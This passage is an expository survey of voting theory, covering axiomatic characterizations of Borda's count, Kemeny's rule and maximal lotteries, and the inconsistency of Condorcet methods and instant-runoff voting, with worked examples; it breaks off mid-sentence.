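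Arrow's impossibility theorem relies on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which allows society's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders them. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that this condition is too strict. Maskin's modified version also allows the ranking to depend on how many alternatives each voter places between x and y.

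The usual argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers, and the modified version still does. In Maskin's example, 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. Plurality voting elects Trump. If the 25% move Rubio to last place, it elects Kasich. No voter changes the order of Kasich and Trump or places Rubio between them in either case, so even the modified condition forbids the reversal.

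Borda's count satisfies the modified condition because the difference in points between x and y on a ballot depends only on how many places separate them. It violates Arrow's version. If 45 voters submit xzy and 55 submit yxz, x beats y by 145 points to 110. If the 45 change their ballots to xyz, y beats x by 155 to 145, although no voter has changed their order of x and y.

Maskin defends this by treating z's position as evidence of the strength of a voter's preference between x and y. For an observer with no reason to distinguish the alternatives in advance, the expected difference in utility between x and y is larger when z lies between them. This argument shows that the gap is larger, but not that it should count exactly double.

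Neutrality and anonymity determine the exact ratio. Suppose equal numbers of voters submit xyz, yzx and zxy. If society ranked x above y, then by renaming the alternatives it would also have to rank y above z and z above x, which is impossible. So x and y must tie. Two thirds of the voters put x one place above y and one third put y two places above x, so one voter with a two-place preference balances two voters with the opposite one-place preference.

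Maskin proves that Borda's count is the only ranking method that satisfies modified independence and five other conditions: anonymity, neutrality, continuity, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. *Positive responsiveness* requires that if x rises against y on some ballots, x does not fall against y in the result, and any tie between them breaks in x's favour. *Ranking consistency* requires that if several groups arrive at the same complete ranking without ties, the alternative at the top of that ranking also comes top when the groups vote together. This condition is much weaker than Young's consistency, and Maskin shows that many methods outside Young's class satisfy it, including instant-runoff voting.

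Maskin's proof combines groups using only ranking consistency, not full consistency. It shows that any electorate in which x and y have equal Borda totals is a mixture of a few simple electorates in which symmetry forces x and y to tie. Ranking consistency does not apply to ties, so Maskin changes a few ballots in each part until all the parts have the same strict ranking with x on top, then repeats this with y on top. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies that x and y tie in the whole electorate.

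*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) describes rules that are possible without ranking consistency. One of them sorts the ballots into two families, with abc, bca and cab in one and acb, bac and cba in the other. It counts Borda points separately in each family, multiplies each family's points by the sum of two and that family's share of the voters, and adds the results. Modified independence holds because the order of two alternatives on a ballot and the number of places between them identify the ballot's family.

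The first group below uses the numbers from Gendler's example with 31 voters. The second shows how the rule violates ranking consistency.

| Ballots | Borda totals of a, b, c | Ranking under Gendler's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19 abc, 8 bca, 4 bac | 42, 43, 8 | a, b, c |
| 10 acb, 17 bac, 2 bca | 37, 38, 12 | a, b, c |
| All 60 voters | 79, 81, 20 | b, a, c |

In the first group, a leads b by 3 Borda points among the 27 voters in the first family and trails by 4 points among the four voters in the second. The larger family has the larger multiplier, which turns b's overall lead of one point into a narrow win for a. For the same reason, a also wins in the second group, where the families are reversed. In the union, the families are almost equal in size, so their multipliers are nearly equal and b wins.

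Maskin's theorem and Gendler's examples are therefore compatible. Maskin cites a rule of this kind to show that ranking consistency is necessary. Gendler also proves that if a finite electorate may cast ballots from only one of the two families, the only rules satisfying anonymity, neutrality and modified independence are Borda's count, its reverse, and the rule that ties all alternatives.

Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A characterization of Black's voting rule*, give a derivation that does not use consistency. They keep the set of voters fixed and use two axioms. *Pairwise compensation* concerns two voters who rank x and y in opposite orders, each with at least one alternative in between. If both gaps narrow by one place, society's ranking of x and y must not change. This step can be repeated until only the voters on one side have gaps. *Quasi-majoritarianism* then ranks x and y by adding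 each side's number of votes to the number of alternatives left in its gaps.

In one of their examples, two voters prefer x to y and three prefer y to x. The voters who prefer x rank a total of four alternatives between the two, and the voters who prefer y rank a total of two. Each narrowing removes one alternative from each side, so after two narrowings, two remain for x and none for y. Adding these to the number of voters on each side gives x four and y three, so x ranks higher. The Borda count also puts x ahead, by 13 to 12.

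The four results assume the following:

| | Outcome | Voters | Condition on merging groups | Other axioms | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young (1974) | Set of winners | Any finite number | Full consistency | Neutrality, faithfulness, cancellation | Borda |
| Maskin | Ranking | A continuum | Ranking consistency | Modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity | Borda |
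| Gendler | Ranking of three | A continuum, or a large enough fixed number | None | Modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, Pareto principle | Borda and others |
| Barberà and Bossert | Ranking | A fixed finite number | None | Quasi-majoritarianism, pairwise compensation | Borda |

Maskin leaves open how far the theorem extends to finite electorates and to rules that choose only winners.

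### Choosing axioms to fit a rule

One objection is that people can choose the last axiom to suit the rule they already favour. Nathan's generalization of approval voting shows how easily this can happen. In this family of rules, a ballot that approves k candidates gives each of them 1/k^(1/p) points. Setting p = 1 splits one point equally among the approved candidates, and approval voting is the limit as p goes to infinity. In one of Nathan's examples, the same ballots elect three different candidates under p = 1, p = 2 and approval voting.

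Nathan characterizes each of these rules by altering cancellation so that all alternatives must tie when they have the same score for that value of p. Such an axiom already includes the points, so it gives someone who prefers another value no reason to change their mind. Fishburn's cancellation condition has a milder form of the same problem, because it assumes an approval is worth the same on a short ballot as on a long one. Sekiguchi's 2012 characterization of plurality assumes that only voters' first choices matter, and quasi-majoritarianism assumes that one alternative in a gap is worth one vote.

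Barberà and Bossert face the objection because they also characterize Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. They quote Young and Levenglick, who called it a "somewhat ad hoc proposal". Barberà and Bossert's theorem applies the two Borda axioms only where no Condorcet winner exists, and requires a Condorcet winner to come first. Under a fourth axiom, adding candidates above all the old ones on every ballot does not change how the old ones rank, as long as there is still no Condorcet winner. They present the theorem as a response to Young and Levenglick because it starts from comparisons they consider natural. But it takes its division into two cases from Black's rule, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who objected to that division.

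A characterization can locate a disagreement without settling it. Two people may both accept symmetry and consistency, yet one favours Borda's count and the other plurality. In an election with one abc ballot and one cab ballot, Borda's count elects a, while plurality ties a and c. The supporter of reduction says that b should not matter, because both voters prefer a to b. Maskin's argument implies that b does matter, because its place between a and c on the first ballot is evidence that this voter has the stronger preference between those two. People can debate whether b should matter without mentioning points.

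The case for a rule is also stronger if different sets of axioms lead to it. Vorsatz's *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* derives approval voting from anonymity, neutrality, strategy-proofness and strict monotonicity, without consistency. Someone who rejects consistency may therefore still have a reason to accept approval voting. But the number of characterizations does little to recommend a rule, since plurality has at least five.

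Merlin raises a different problem, which is that an axiom excludes a rule even if the rule rarely violates it. Lepelley's majority condition is an example. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place t points and a last place 0, with t between 0 and 1. The rule can then reject an alternative that a majority ranks first only if that majority is at most 1/(2 − t) of the voters. This limit is two thirds for Borda's count with three alternatives and about 50.03% for t = 0.001, yet the axiom excludes both rules.

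## Why methods that elect the Condorcet winner are inconsistent

A *Condorcet method* is a rule that elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. These methods differ only in what they do when there is none. Young and Levenglick proved that no Condorcet method for three or more alternatives is consistent. (Many authors call these methods "Condorcet-consistent", which has nothing to do with the consistency axiom.) The conflict arises for rules that return a set of winners, but not for Kemeny's rule, which returns rankings, or maximal lotteries, which return probabilities. Merlin's complaint that an axiom excludes a rule even if the rule rarely violates it also applies to consistency.

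### Nine voters

Suppose the three voters in group 1 submit abc, abc and bac, and the six voters in group 2 submit cba, bac and acb, each twice. The head-to-head votes are as follows:

| | a against b | b against c | a against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2–1 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Group 2 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| Both together | 4–5 | 5–4 | 7–2 |

In group 1, a beats both rivals, so a Condorcet method elects a alone. In group 2, the majorities form a cycle, with b beating a, a beating c and c beating b. Renaming a as c, c as b and b as a turns each of the three rankings into another of the three, so the ballots stay the same except that different voters cast them. An anonymous rule must ignore that difference, so by neutrality all three alternatives must win.

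The two groups therefore elect {a} and {a, b, c}, and consistency requires the nine voters together to elect a alone. But b beats both rivals by five votes to four, so a Condorcet method must elect b.

This proof uses anonymity and neutrality only to show that a wins in group 2, but it doesn't need them. Some alternative must win there. If a wins, the proof works as before. If b wins, we replace group 1 with three voters who rank the alternatives bca, bca and cba. They elect b alone, but c is the Condorcet winner among all nine voters. If c wins, we replace group 1 with cab, cab and acb. These voters elect c alone, but a is the Condorcet winner among all nine.

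*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, by Brandt, Dong and Peters, gives this proof with b and c exchanged and credits it to Keyvan Kardel. Earlier versions needed 13 voters. Either half of consistency is enough for the contradiction, since each rules out b as the sole winner.

### How small the electorate can be

Hervé Moulin asked in a 2022 lecture how few voters are enough for the conflict to arise. Brandt, Dong and Peters answered this for three candidates with a *SAT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They used a true-or-false variable for whether each candidate wins in each profile, and wrote consistency and the election of Condorcet winners as conditions on these variables. A solution describes a voting rule with both properties, so if the solver shows that there is no solution, no such rule exists.

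| Requirements besides electing Condorcet winners | Fewest voters at which no rule meets them |
|---|---|
| Consistency, anonymity and neutrality | 5 |
| Consistency and anonymity | 8 |
| Consistency | 8 |
| Only that shared winners still win in the union | 9 |

Every Condorcet method for three candidates violates consistency once there are at least eight voters. There is no readable proof of this that doesn't assume anonymity, since the smallest contradictions Brandt, Dong and Peters extracted without it involve hundreds of profiles. Assuming anonymity, they give a proof about a page long.

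The bound of eight is exact, because a consistent Condorcet method exists for up to seven voters. It is a variant of *maximin*, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Condorcet proposed maximin for three candidates in 1785, and several later methods coincide with it in that case. The variant chooses among the maximin winners using a table of points that favours some candidates by name, so it is unsuitable for real elections.

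Maximin violates consistency with four voters. The ballots abc, bca and cab produce a three-way tie, and a single acb ballot elects a. Consistency therefore requires a alone to win when the four ballots are combined, but maximin ties a and c because neither loses a head-to-head contest.

Five voters are enough to prove the inconsistency. Suppose one voter submits abc and another bac. If c won, consistency would make c win again after adding a cab voter, who alone would elect c. But a beats both rivals by two votes to one among these three voters, so c can't win with the first two. Exchanging a and b swaps those two ballots, so a and b tie by symmetry. Now add three voters who submit abc, bca and cab. All three candidates tie among these voters, also by symmetry. Consistency then requires the five voters together to elect both a and b, but a method that elects the Condorcet winner must elect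 a alone, because a beats each rival by three votes to two.

Florian Grundbacher observed that these five ballots can also be used to explain the conflict through Young's theorem. Both a and b have two first places, two second places and one third place, so no scoring rule, simple or composite, can elect a alone.

Condorcet also gave an example in which scoring by points fails to elect the Condorcet winner. In it, 81 voters cast 30 abc, 1 acb, 29 bac, 10 bca, 10 cab and 1 cba ballots. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 41 votes to 40 and c by 60 to 21. But b has 39 first places and 31 second places, while a has 31 first places and 39 second places, and each has 11 third places. Any scoring rule that gives more points for a higher place therefore elects b.

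### The no-show paradox

A single voter joining an electorate is a special case of two groups merging. If a wins an election and a voter who ranks a first joins, consistency and faithfulness require a to win alone. The more general *participation* condition requires, for rules that always choose one winner, that no voter get a worse result by voting than by staying home. A violation is called the *no-show paradox*. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams first observed it in the single transferable vote, whose single-winner form is instant-runoff voting. Scoring rules avoid it if their points never increase from first place to last, because then no ballot gives an alternative more points than one its voter prefers.

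Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four alternatives and 25 voters, every Condorcet method that chooses one winner violates participation. Kardel later reduced the number of voters to 21. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced it to 12 and proved that 11 is not enough when there are four alternatives.

The proof for 12 voters starts with ten voters, who cast two abdc ballots, three bdca, two dcab and three cabd. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves this profile unchanged, so we can assume that a or b wins. If c or d wins, the same argument works with the names swapped.

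1. Add two abcd voters. Both prefer a and b to the other two, so by participation a or b still wins.
2. Suppose a wins among these twelve. The three bdca voters rank a last, so if two of them leave, a must still win, or they would have done better to stay home. If an acdb voter then joins, a still wins. But in this profile c beats every rival by six votes to five.
3. So b wins among the twelve. Remove one dcab voter, who ranks b last, and b still wins. Then remove two cabd voters. Without them, the winner can't be anyone they prefer to b, so it is b or d.
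4. Nine voters remain. If b wins, add two bacd voters. Then b must still win, but a beats b and c by six votes to five and d by seven to four. If d wins, remove an abcd voter and add three dcba voters. Then d must still win, but b beats a and c by six votes to five and d by seven to four.

Every case contradicts the election of the Condorcet winner. A direct search for this argument would have needed more than 400 billion variables for seven voters, so Brandt, Geist and Peters first considered only rules that depend on head-to-head margins. This made electorates of up to about 16 voters feasible. The contradiction they found at 12 voters used ten of the 24 possible rankings. They then searched the profiles built from those ten rankings, without assuming anything about margins, and found a contradiction there too. For 11 voters, the solver instead returned a rule that satisfies participation,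 as a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries. The rule elects a maximin winner in 99.8% of these entries.

If a rule may declare ties, whether it satisfies participation depends on how voters compare sets of winners. With four or more alternatives, if voters judge a set by its best member, participation becomes incompatible with always electing the Condorcet winner at 17 voters. If they judge it by its worst member, this happens at 14.

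Moulin showed that with three alternatives, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation and so avoids the no-show paradox. Brandt, Dong and Peters proved a converse, also for three alternatives, that assumes voters judge a set of winners by its best member. Any homogeneous Condorcet method that avoids the paradox must then choose its winners from among the maximin winners. If the method is also continuous, it must be maximin itself.

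A small election shows why other methods fail. Two voters submit abc, two submit bca and one submits cab, so a beats b by three votes to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two. Copeland's method ties all three, since each wins one contest. Now two cba voters join. Candidate b beats both a and c by four votes to three, so every Condorcet method elects b alone. Their joining turned a tie that included their favourite into a win for their second choice. Maximin avoids this because it did not elect c in the original election, where c had the worst defeat.

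With three candidates, a Condorcet method can guarantee that no voter gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining, but it cannot be consistent. So someone who values consistency mainly because it protects individual voters has less reason to reject maximin in a three-candidate election than the impossibility theorem suggests.

### Runoffs

Inconsistency is not peculiar to Condorcet methods. Instant-runoff voting drops the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats this until someone has a majority. It can reject a Condorcet winner, and it is also inconsistent, as 13 voters are enough to show:

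| | First places for a, b, c | Who drops out | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: two abc, three bac, three cab | 2, 3, 3 | a | b beats c, 5–3 |
| Group 2: two abc, three bac | 2, 3, 0 | c | b beats a, 3–2 |
| Both together | 4, 6, 3 | c | a beats b, 7–6 |

Candidate b wins in both groups but loses in their union. In group 1, a is eliminated before facing b, whom a would have beaten by five votes to three. In the union, the second group's ballots prevent a's elimination, and a then beats b.

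McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, point out that such a reversal is possible only if the two groups eliminate candidates in different orders. If the orders are the same, both final counts are between the same two candidates, and the winner's leads add up. Courtin, Mbih, Moyouwou and colleagues (2010), in *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules*, proved that every rule that eliminates candidates in stages based on points can violate consistency.

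This makes counting harder for election officials. Under a scoring rule, each precinct can count its own ballots and report one total per candidate. Under instant-runoff voting, a central office needs to know how many ballots have each ranking, because the precincts' own results do not determine the winner.

### How often it happens

A Condorcet method can violate consistency only when at least one of the groups has no Condorcet winner. If *a* is the Condorcet winner in two groups, *a* has a majority over each rival in both, and therefore in their union. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines data in which 86% of elections have a Condorcet winner. The data include Formula 1 results as elections, so this figure is only a rough guide to political contests.

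Most estimates of how often a method violates consistency come from drawing two groups at random and checking whether they elect the same candidate separately but not together. Brandt, Dong and Peters report two such results for Condorcet methods with three candidates. In simulations, Courtin, Mbih and Moyouwou (2014) found low frequencies for every method they tried, with maximin lowest. Sophie Heilmaier (2020) calculated that in very large electorates, maximin violates consistency for 0.37% of the pairs of profiles with the same winner, if all profiles are equally likely. Black's rule and plurality voting with a runoff have higher rates. For instant-runoff voting, Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman (2014) estimated a frequency of about 0.02% with at least 1,000 voters, using a model in which voters prefer candidates whose opinions are close to their own.

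McCune and Wilson took the ballots of 416 real instant-runoff elections in the United States and Scotland, including some held by the American Psychological Association, and reduced each to its last three candidates. They then checked whether the voters could be divided into two groups that would both elect the same losing candidate. They found such a division in 103 elections, or 24.8%. No such division exists when one candidate has more than half of the first-place votes, because that candidate must have a majority in at least one of the groups.

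When the division had to keep precincts whole, the share fell to only 3.0%, or 9 of the 304 elections with precinct data. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, for example, Nick Resnick won among voters in the two northernmost precincts and among everyone else, but lost the election. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, Nick Begich finished third, but hundreds of ways of dividing the state's legislative districts into two groups make him the winner in both. McCune and Wilson found no such division into two connected regions.

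The figures of 0.02% and 24.8% are compatible because the higher one includes every election in which at least one possible division of the voters produces a reversal, and a large election has an enormous number of possible divisions. McCune and Wilson argue that a losing candidate has a real grievance if both groups in a division chose them. They accept that the grievance is weaker when the voters in each group have nothing in common, so the precinct figure is more relevant to the usual argument about merging districts. They did not run the same test on Condorcet methods, so their percentages cannot show how those methods compare.

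### What a tie leaves out

Even rare violations of consistency would matter if they were clearly mistakes, but defenders of Condorcet methods deny that they are. They think a group's choice set leaves out relevant information about its ballots. In the nine-voter example, four of the six voters in group 2 prefer b to a. But the group's ballots produce a three-way tie, so consistency requires that adding the group to another electorate leave that electorate's winners unchanged.

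Most Condorcet methods do ignore a group that is balanced in every head-to-head contest. Adding such a group changes no margin, but adding a cycle does. To see the effect of a cycle, take group 1 and add the ballots cba, bac and acb some number of times:

| Copies of the cycle | a against b | b against c | Maximin elects | Borda elects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a by 1 | b by 3 | a | a |
| 1 | tied | b by 2 | a, b | a |
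| 2 | b by 1 | b by 1 | b | a |
| 3 | b by 2 | tied | b | a |
| 4 | b by 3 | c by 1 | b | a |

Candidate a beats c in every row. With two or more copies, maximin elects b because b's worst result is two votes better than a's. Borda's count always elects a, because each copy gives every candidate three points.

A supporter of consistency can say that the cycle is no evidence for b, because its majority for b over a is matched by equally large majorities for a over c and for c over b. Defenders of Condorcet's principle reply that these majorities cancel only while all three candidates are serious contenders. Every voter in group 1 ranks c last, and in the full electorate c loses to a by seven votes to two and to b by five to four. If c withdrew, any reasonable rule would elect b by five votes to four. It is hard to see why the presence of a candidate who loses to both of the others should make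 a the winner instead.

Borda's supporters explain this with Maskin's argument about strength of preference. Five of the nine voters prefer b to a, and all five rank them next to each other. Four prefer a to b, and two of these rank c in between. On Maskin's view, those two ballots show a stronger preference and can outweigh a majority of one vote. Borda's count elects a by 11 points to 10. Someone who rejects Maskin's view will not accept consistency as a reason to overrule the majority.

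## Consistent choice of rankings and of lotteries

The nine-voter proof depends on an election's outcome being a set of winning candidates. Group 1 elects {a} and group 2 elects {a, b, c}. These sets overlap in a, so consistency requires the combined group to elect a. If an election instead returns rankings of all the candidates, or lotteries over them, consistency still requires the combined group to choose the outcomes that the two groups share. But different pairs of groups then have outcomes in common, and consistency becomes compatible with Condorcet's principle.

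### Comparing candidates two at a time

For procedures that return a single ranking, with ties allowed, Smith applied consistency to each pair of candidates separately, so it covers two groups that agree about a and b even if they disagree about everyone else. The symmetric procedures with this property are exactly those that rank candidates by the totals of a simple or composite scoring rule. Young (1974) gave a shorter proof in *A Note on Preference Aggregation*, which Merlin reproduces, using the same convexity argument as for the theorem about winners.

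Majority voting is not a counterexample, because majority comparisons can form a cycle, which is not a ranking. It does treat all voters and candidates alike, and if a majority in each of two groups prefers a to b, so does a majority of the union. But if the outcome must be a ranking, one voter each for abc, bca and cab can produce only a three-way tie, by symmetry. Consistency then implies that adding these ballots to any electorate changes nothing, whereas majority voting counts them as one net vote each for a over b, b over c and c over a.

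More procedures qualify if the comparisons need not form a ranking. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* proves that the symmetric, consistent and continuous comparisons are those that score each pair of candidates by their two positions on each ballot. Majority voting gives candidate a one point against candidate b for each ballot that ranks a above b, and subtracts one for each ballot that ranks b above a. Borda's count adds or subtracts the number of places between them instead. Such comparisons can be cyclic, so a further step is needed to turn them into an outcome.

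### Kemeny's rule

In 1959, the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking closest to the ballots. For each possible ranking, *Kemeny's rule* counts the pairs of candidates that each ballot puts in the opposite order and adds up these counts. It returns every ranking with the lowest total.

In the nine-voter example, group 1 submitted abc twice and bac once, and group 2 submitted cba, bac and acb twice each. The ranking bac has eight disagreements with group 2, since two voters prefer a to b, two prefer c to a, and four prefer c to b.

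| Ranking | Disagreements in group 1 | Disagreements in group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| acb | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| bac | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| bca | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| cab | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| cba | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Group 1 chooses {abc}, group 2 chooses {acb, bac, cba}, and the nine voters together choose {bac}. The first two sets do not overlap, so consistency for rankings does not restrict what the nine voters choose together.

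When the sets do overlap, Kemeny's rule chooses exactly the overlap, because disagreements add up across groups just as points do under a scoring rule. For example, if one bac voter joins group 2, the disagreement totals for acb, bac and cba become 10, 8 and 10, so only bac remains.

The top choices alone are not consistent. They are {a} in group 1, {a, b, c} in group 2 and {b} in the union, as Condorcet's principle requires. Group 1's chosen ranking is abc and one of group 2's three is acb. These rankings both put a first and differ only in the order of b and c, but the axiom does not apply because the groups have no chosen ranking in common. Kemeny's rule therefore does not guarantee that two districts that elect the same candidate will still elect that candidate after a merger, even though that guarantee is a reason to accept consistency.

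Young and Levenglick remark that consistency for rankings seems less demanding than consistency for winners but does not follow from it. Their three-candidate example ranks the Borda winner first and orders the other two by comparing sums of squared ballot counts. The winners are consistent, but the rankings are not, because the square of a combined count is not the sum of the groups' squares. Instant-runoff winners, by contrast, are inconsistent, but if two groups eliminate candidates in the same order, without ties, their union eliminates them in that order too.

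Kemeny's rule is a scoring rule in Myerson's sense, with rankings as the alternatives. A ranking loses one point for each pair of candidates that a ballot orders differently, and the ranking with the highest total wins. But Myerson's theorem requires that any two rankings be interchangeable, and neutrality between candidates is a much weaker condition. With three candidates, the six possible rankings can be permuted in 720 ways, but renaming the candidates produces only six of these permutations.

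Many rules for rankings are therefore both consistent and neutral. Kemeny suggested two, the *median*, which is the rule described above, and the *mean*, which minimizes the sum of the squared numbers of disagreements between each ballot and the ranking. Both are consistent for rankings because they add up totals over voters. If three voters submit abc and two submit bca, the median is abc, with 4 disagreements against 5 for bac. The mean is bac, with a sum of squares of 5 against 8 for abc. Only the median puts the Condorcet winner first, since a beats both b and c by three votes to two. Young and Levenglick considered this an excellent reason to prefer the median.

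### Young and Levenglick's theorem

Kemeny's rule is the only rule that returns sets of rankings and satisfies three axioms:

- **neutrality:** renaming the candidates on every ballot renames them in the chosen rankings;
- **consistency:** if the sets of rankings chosen by two groups overlap, their union chooses exactly the overlap;
- **the Condorcet property for rankings:** if a majority prefers a to b, no chosen ranking has b directly above a. If a and b tie, then exchanging them in a chosen ranking where they are neighbours gives another chosen ranking.

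The theorem does not assume anonymity. If every head-to-head contest is tied, swapping two neighbouring candidates in a chosen ranking gives another chosen ranking. Repeated swaps reach every ranking, so every ranking is chosen. The argument used with cancellation for Borda's count then shows that the result depends only on the head-to-head margins.

With three candidates, the rest of the proof is short. Let p, q and r be the margins of a over b, b over c and a over c, where a negative margin means that the majority prefers the second candidate. The ranking abc has no more disagreements than any other exactly when p, q, p + r and q + r are all nonnegative. Any margins that meet these conditions are a weighted sum of the following four patterns, with nonnegative weights. For instance, if r is negative, the weights are −r for the cycle, p + r for the first pattern and q + r for the second.

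| Margins | Rankings that the axioms allow |
|---|---|
| a beats b, other contests tied | abc, acb, cab |
| b beats c, other contests tied | abc, bac, bca |
| a beats c, other contests tied | abc, acb, bac |
| a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by the same margin | abc, bca, cab |

In the first row, the Condorcet property excludes bac and cba, where b is directly above a. It also excludes bca, because exchanging the tied neighbours c and a would give bac. The other three rankings can be turned into one another by exchanging tied neighbours, so the rule must choose all of them. The second and third rows work in the same way. In the last row, the Condorcet property excludes the three rankings that have a loser directly above the candidate that beat it, and neutrality requires the rule to treat the remaining three alike.

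These are also the rankings that Kemeny's rule chooses, and abc appears in every row. For any mixture of the patterns, consistency therefore requires the rankings common to all the rows in the mixture. Kemeny's rule is consistent, so it chooses the same ones. By neutrality, the argument works for any other ranking in place of abc, and every electorate has at least one Kemeny ranking. (If the margins are odd, we first double the electorate, which changes no outcome.)

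For more candidates, Young and Levenglick treat the rankings as corners of a many-sided solid and use the separation theorem to find the boundary between the electorates that choose one corner and those that choose a neighbouring one. They also prove a slightly stronger result than the theorem. Suppose we keep only a weak part of the Condorcet property: if a candidate ties every contest, moving that candidate to any position in a chosen ranking gives another chosen ranking. Then the only neutral and consistent rules are Kemeny's rule, its reverse, and the rule that always returns every ranking.

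Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, warns that many authors misstate the theorem by requiring only that a Condorcet winner come first. That version is false, because a composite rule that uses Kemeny's rule and breaks ties in favour of the ranking that agrees best with the Borda totals is also neutral and consistent and always puts a Condorcet winner first. With one abc ballot and one bca ballot, Kemeny's rule returns abc, bac and bca, each with two disagreements, while the composite rule returns only bac. The composite rule violates the second half of the Condorcet property, since a and b tie but it does not return abc.

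### Between Borda's count and Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule gives a ranking the same credit for every pair of candidates it orders as the voter does. Lederer's *bivariate scoring rules* let the credit depend on the two candidates' positions on the ballot. Each rule assigns a nonnegative number s(i, j) to every pair of positions i above j. A ranking gains s(i, j) points if it orders the candidates in those positions as the ballot does, and loses s(i, j) points if it reverses them. The rankings with the highest total over all pairs and ballots win.

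Kemeny's rule has s(i, j) = 1 everywhere. Every scoring rule whose points never increase from first place to last also belongs to the class, with s(i, j) equal to the points for position i minus the points for position j. The credit for putting a above b, summed over the ballots, is then a's point total minus b's, so the best ranking lists the candidates in order of their totals. Other tables give new rules, such as one where the credit is the cube of the distance between the two positions.

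Lederer's rules can rank any subset of the candidates, called the *agenda*, while the ballots still cover all candidates. The theorem states that the bivariate scoring rules are exactly the ones that satisfy six axioms: anonymity, neutrality, continuity, faithfulness, consistency for sets of rankings, and *local agenda consistency*. The last axiom requires that if some candidates are next to one another in a chosen ranking, their order there is also a chosen ranking when the agenda contains only them.

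Local agenda consistency reduces points for whole rankings to points for pairs. Without it, a rule may give any number of points to each combination of a ballot and an outcome. Kemeny's mean is one such rule. Under the mean, an abc voter adds 1 to the case for abc over bac, since the squared disagreements are 0 and 1, but adds 5 to the case for cab over cba, where they are 4 and 9. The weight of this voter's preference for a over b therefore depends on whether c is below or above them in the outcome. Local agenda consistency excludes this because a and b are neighbours in all four rankings, and it requires the order of neighbours to match the choice between them alone.

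Two stronger conditions narrow this class to the familiar rules. In an example of Lederer's that shows the difference, three voters submit abcd, two submit bcda and two submit cdab, and the agenda is {a, b, c}.

| | Borda's count, points from the full ballots | Kemeny's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of a, b and c | cba (13, 12 and 11 points) | abc (8 disagreements) |
| Ranking of a and c alone | ca | ca |
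| Ranking of a, b and c if d is deleted from the ballots | abc (8, 7 and 6 points) | abc |

*Agenda consistency* requires that removing candidates from the agenda deletes them from the chosen rankings and changes nothing else. Borda's count satisfies this if the points always come from the full ballots. Kemeny's rule violates it by ranking a above c when b is on the agenda and c above a when b is not. Its choice of abc is still locally consistent, because a and c are not neighbours in that ranking. *Independence of infeasible alternatives* requires that only the voters' preferences among candidates on the agenda matter. Kemeny's rule satisfies this, but Borda's count scored this way does not, because deleting d from the ballots reverses the whole order.

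Adding agenda consistency to the other axioms leaves exactly the scoring rules with points that never increase. To see why, suppose three voters place a, b and c in positions i, j and k, rotating them so that each candidate holds each position once. The credit for a over b is s(i, j) + s(j, k) − s(i, k), and it is the same for b over c and for c over a. If it were not zero, the choices from pairs would form a cycle, which no ranking of all three could match. It must therefore be zero, so each s(i, j) is the difference between the points for positions i and j. Smith's condition for pairs thus has the same effect here as consistency for whole rankings combined with agenda consistency.

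Adding independence instead leaves only Kemeny's rule. Suppose two voters rank a and b in the same two positions but in opposite orders, so that a and b tie. If one voter moves other candidates without changing the order of a and b, the tie must remain, so the rule must give every pair of positions the same credit. No bivariate scoring rule satisfies both conditions. Lederer points out that adding the Pareto principle to them gives Arrow's theorem.

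### Maximal lotteries

A *lottery* gives each candidate a probability of winning. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 proposed choosing lotteries through a two-player game. Each player names a candidate without knowing the other's choice, and the player whose candidate loses the head-to-head contest pays the other the majority margin. A *maximal lottery* is an optimal strategy in this game, meaning that its expected margin against every candidate is at least zero. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery gives that candidate a probability of 1.

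Consider group 1 together with four copies of the cycle cba, bac and acb, which makes 15 voters. Candidate b beats a by 3 votes, a beats c by 7, and c beats b by 1. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a has 1/11, b has 7/11 and c has 3/11. We can check this by calculating the expected margin against each candidate:

- against a: (7/11) · 3 − (3/11) · 7 = 0;
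- against b: (3/11) · 1 − (1/11) · 3 = 0;
- against c: (1/11) · 7 − (7/11) · 1 = 0.

Candidate a, whom Borda's count elects here, is the least likely winner under the lottery.

Maximal lotteries avoid the contradiction in the nine-voter election. Group 1 elects a for certain. In group 2, the three margins of the cycle are equal, so the only maximal lottery gives each candidate probability 1/3. The two groups therefore have no maximal lottery in common, and consistency allows the union to elect b for certain. With choice sets, the tie in group 2 counts a as a winner, so a wins in both groups.

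The agreement concerns lotteries, not the candidates who eventually win. If group 2's lottery picks a, which happens one time in three, then a has won in both groups, but b wins in the union. The usual argument about merging districts is about who takes office, so maximal lotteries do not answer that objection to Condorcet methods.

### A shared lottery stays chosen

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, use a weaker axiom than full consistency. *Population-consistency* requires that any lottery chosen by two groups also be chosen by their union:

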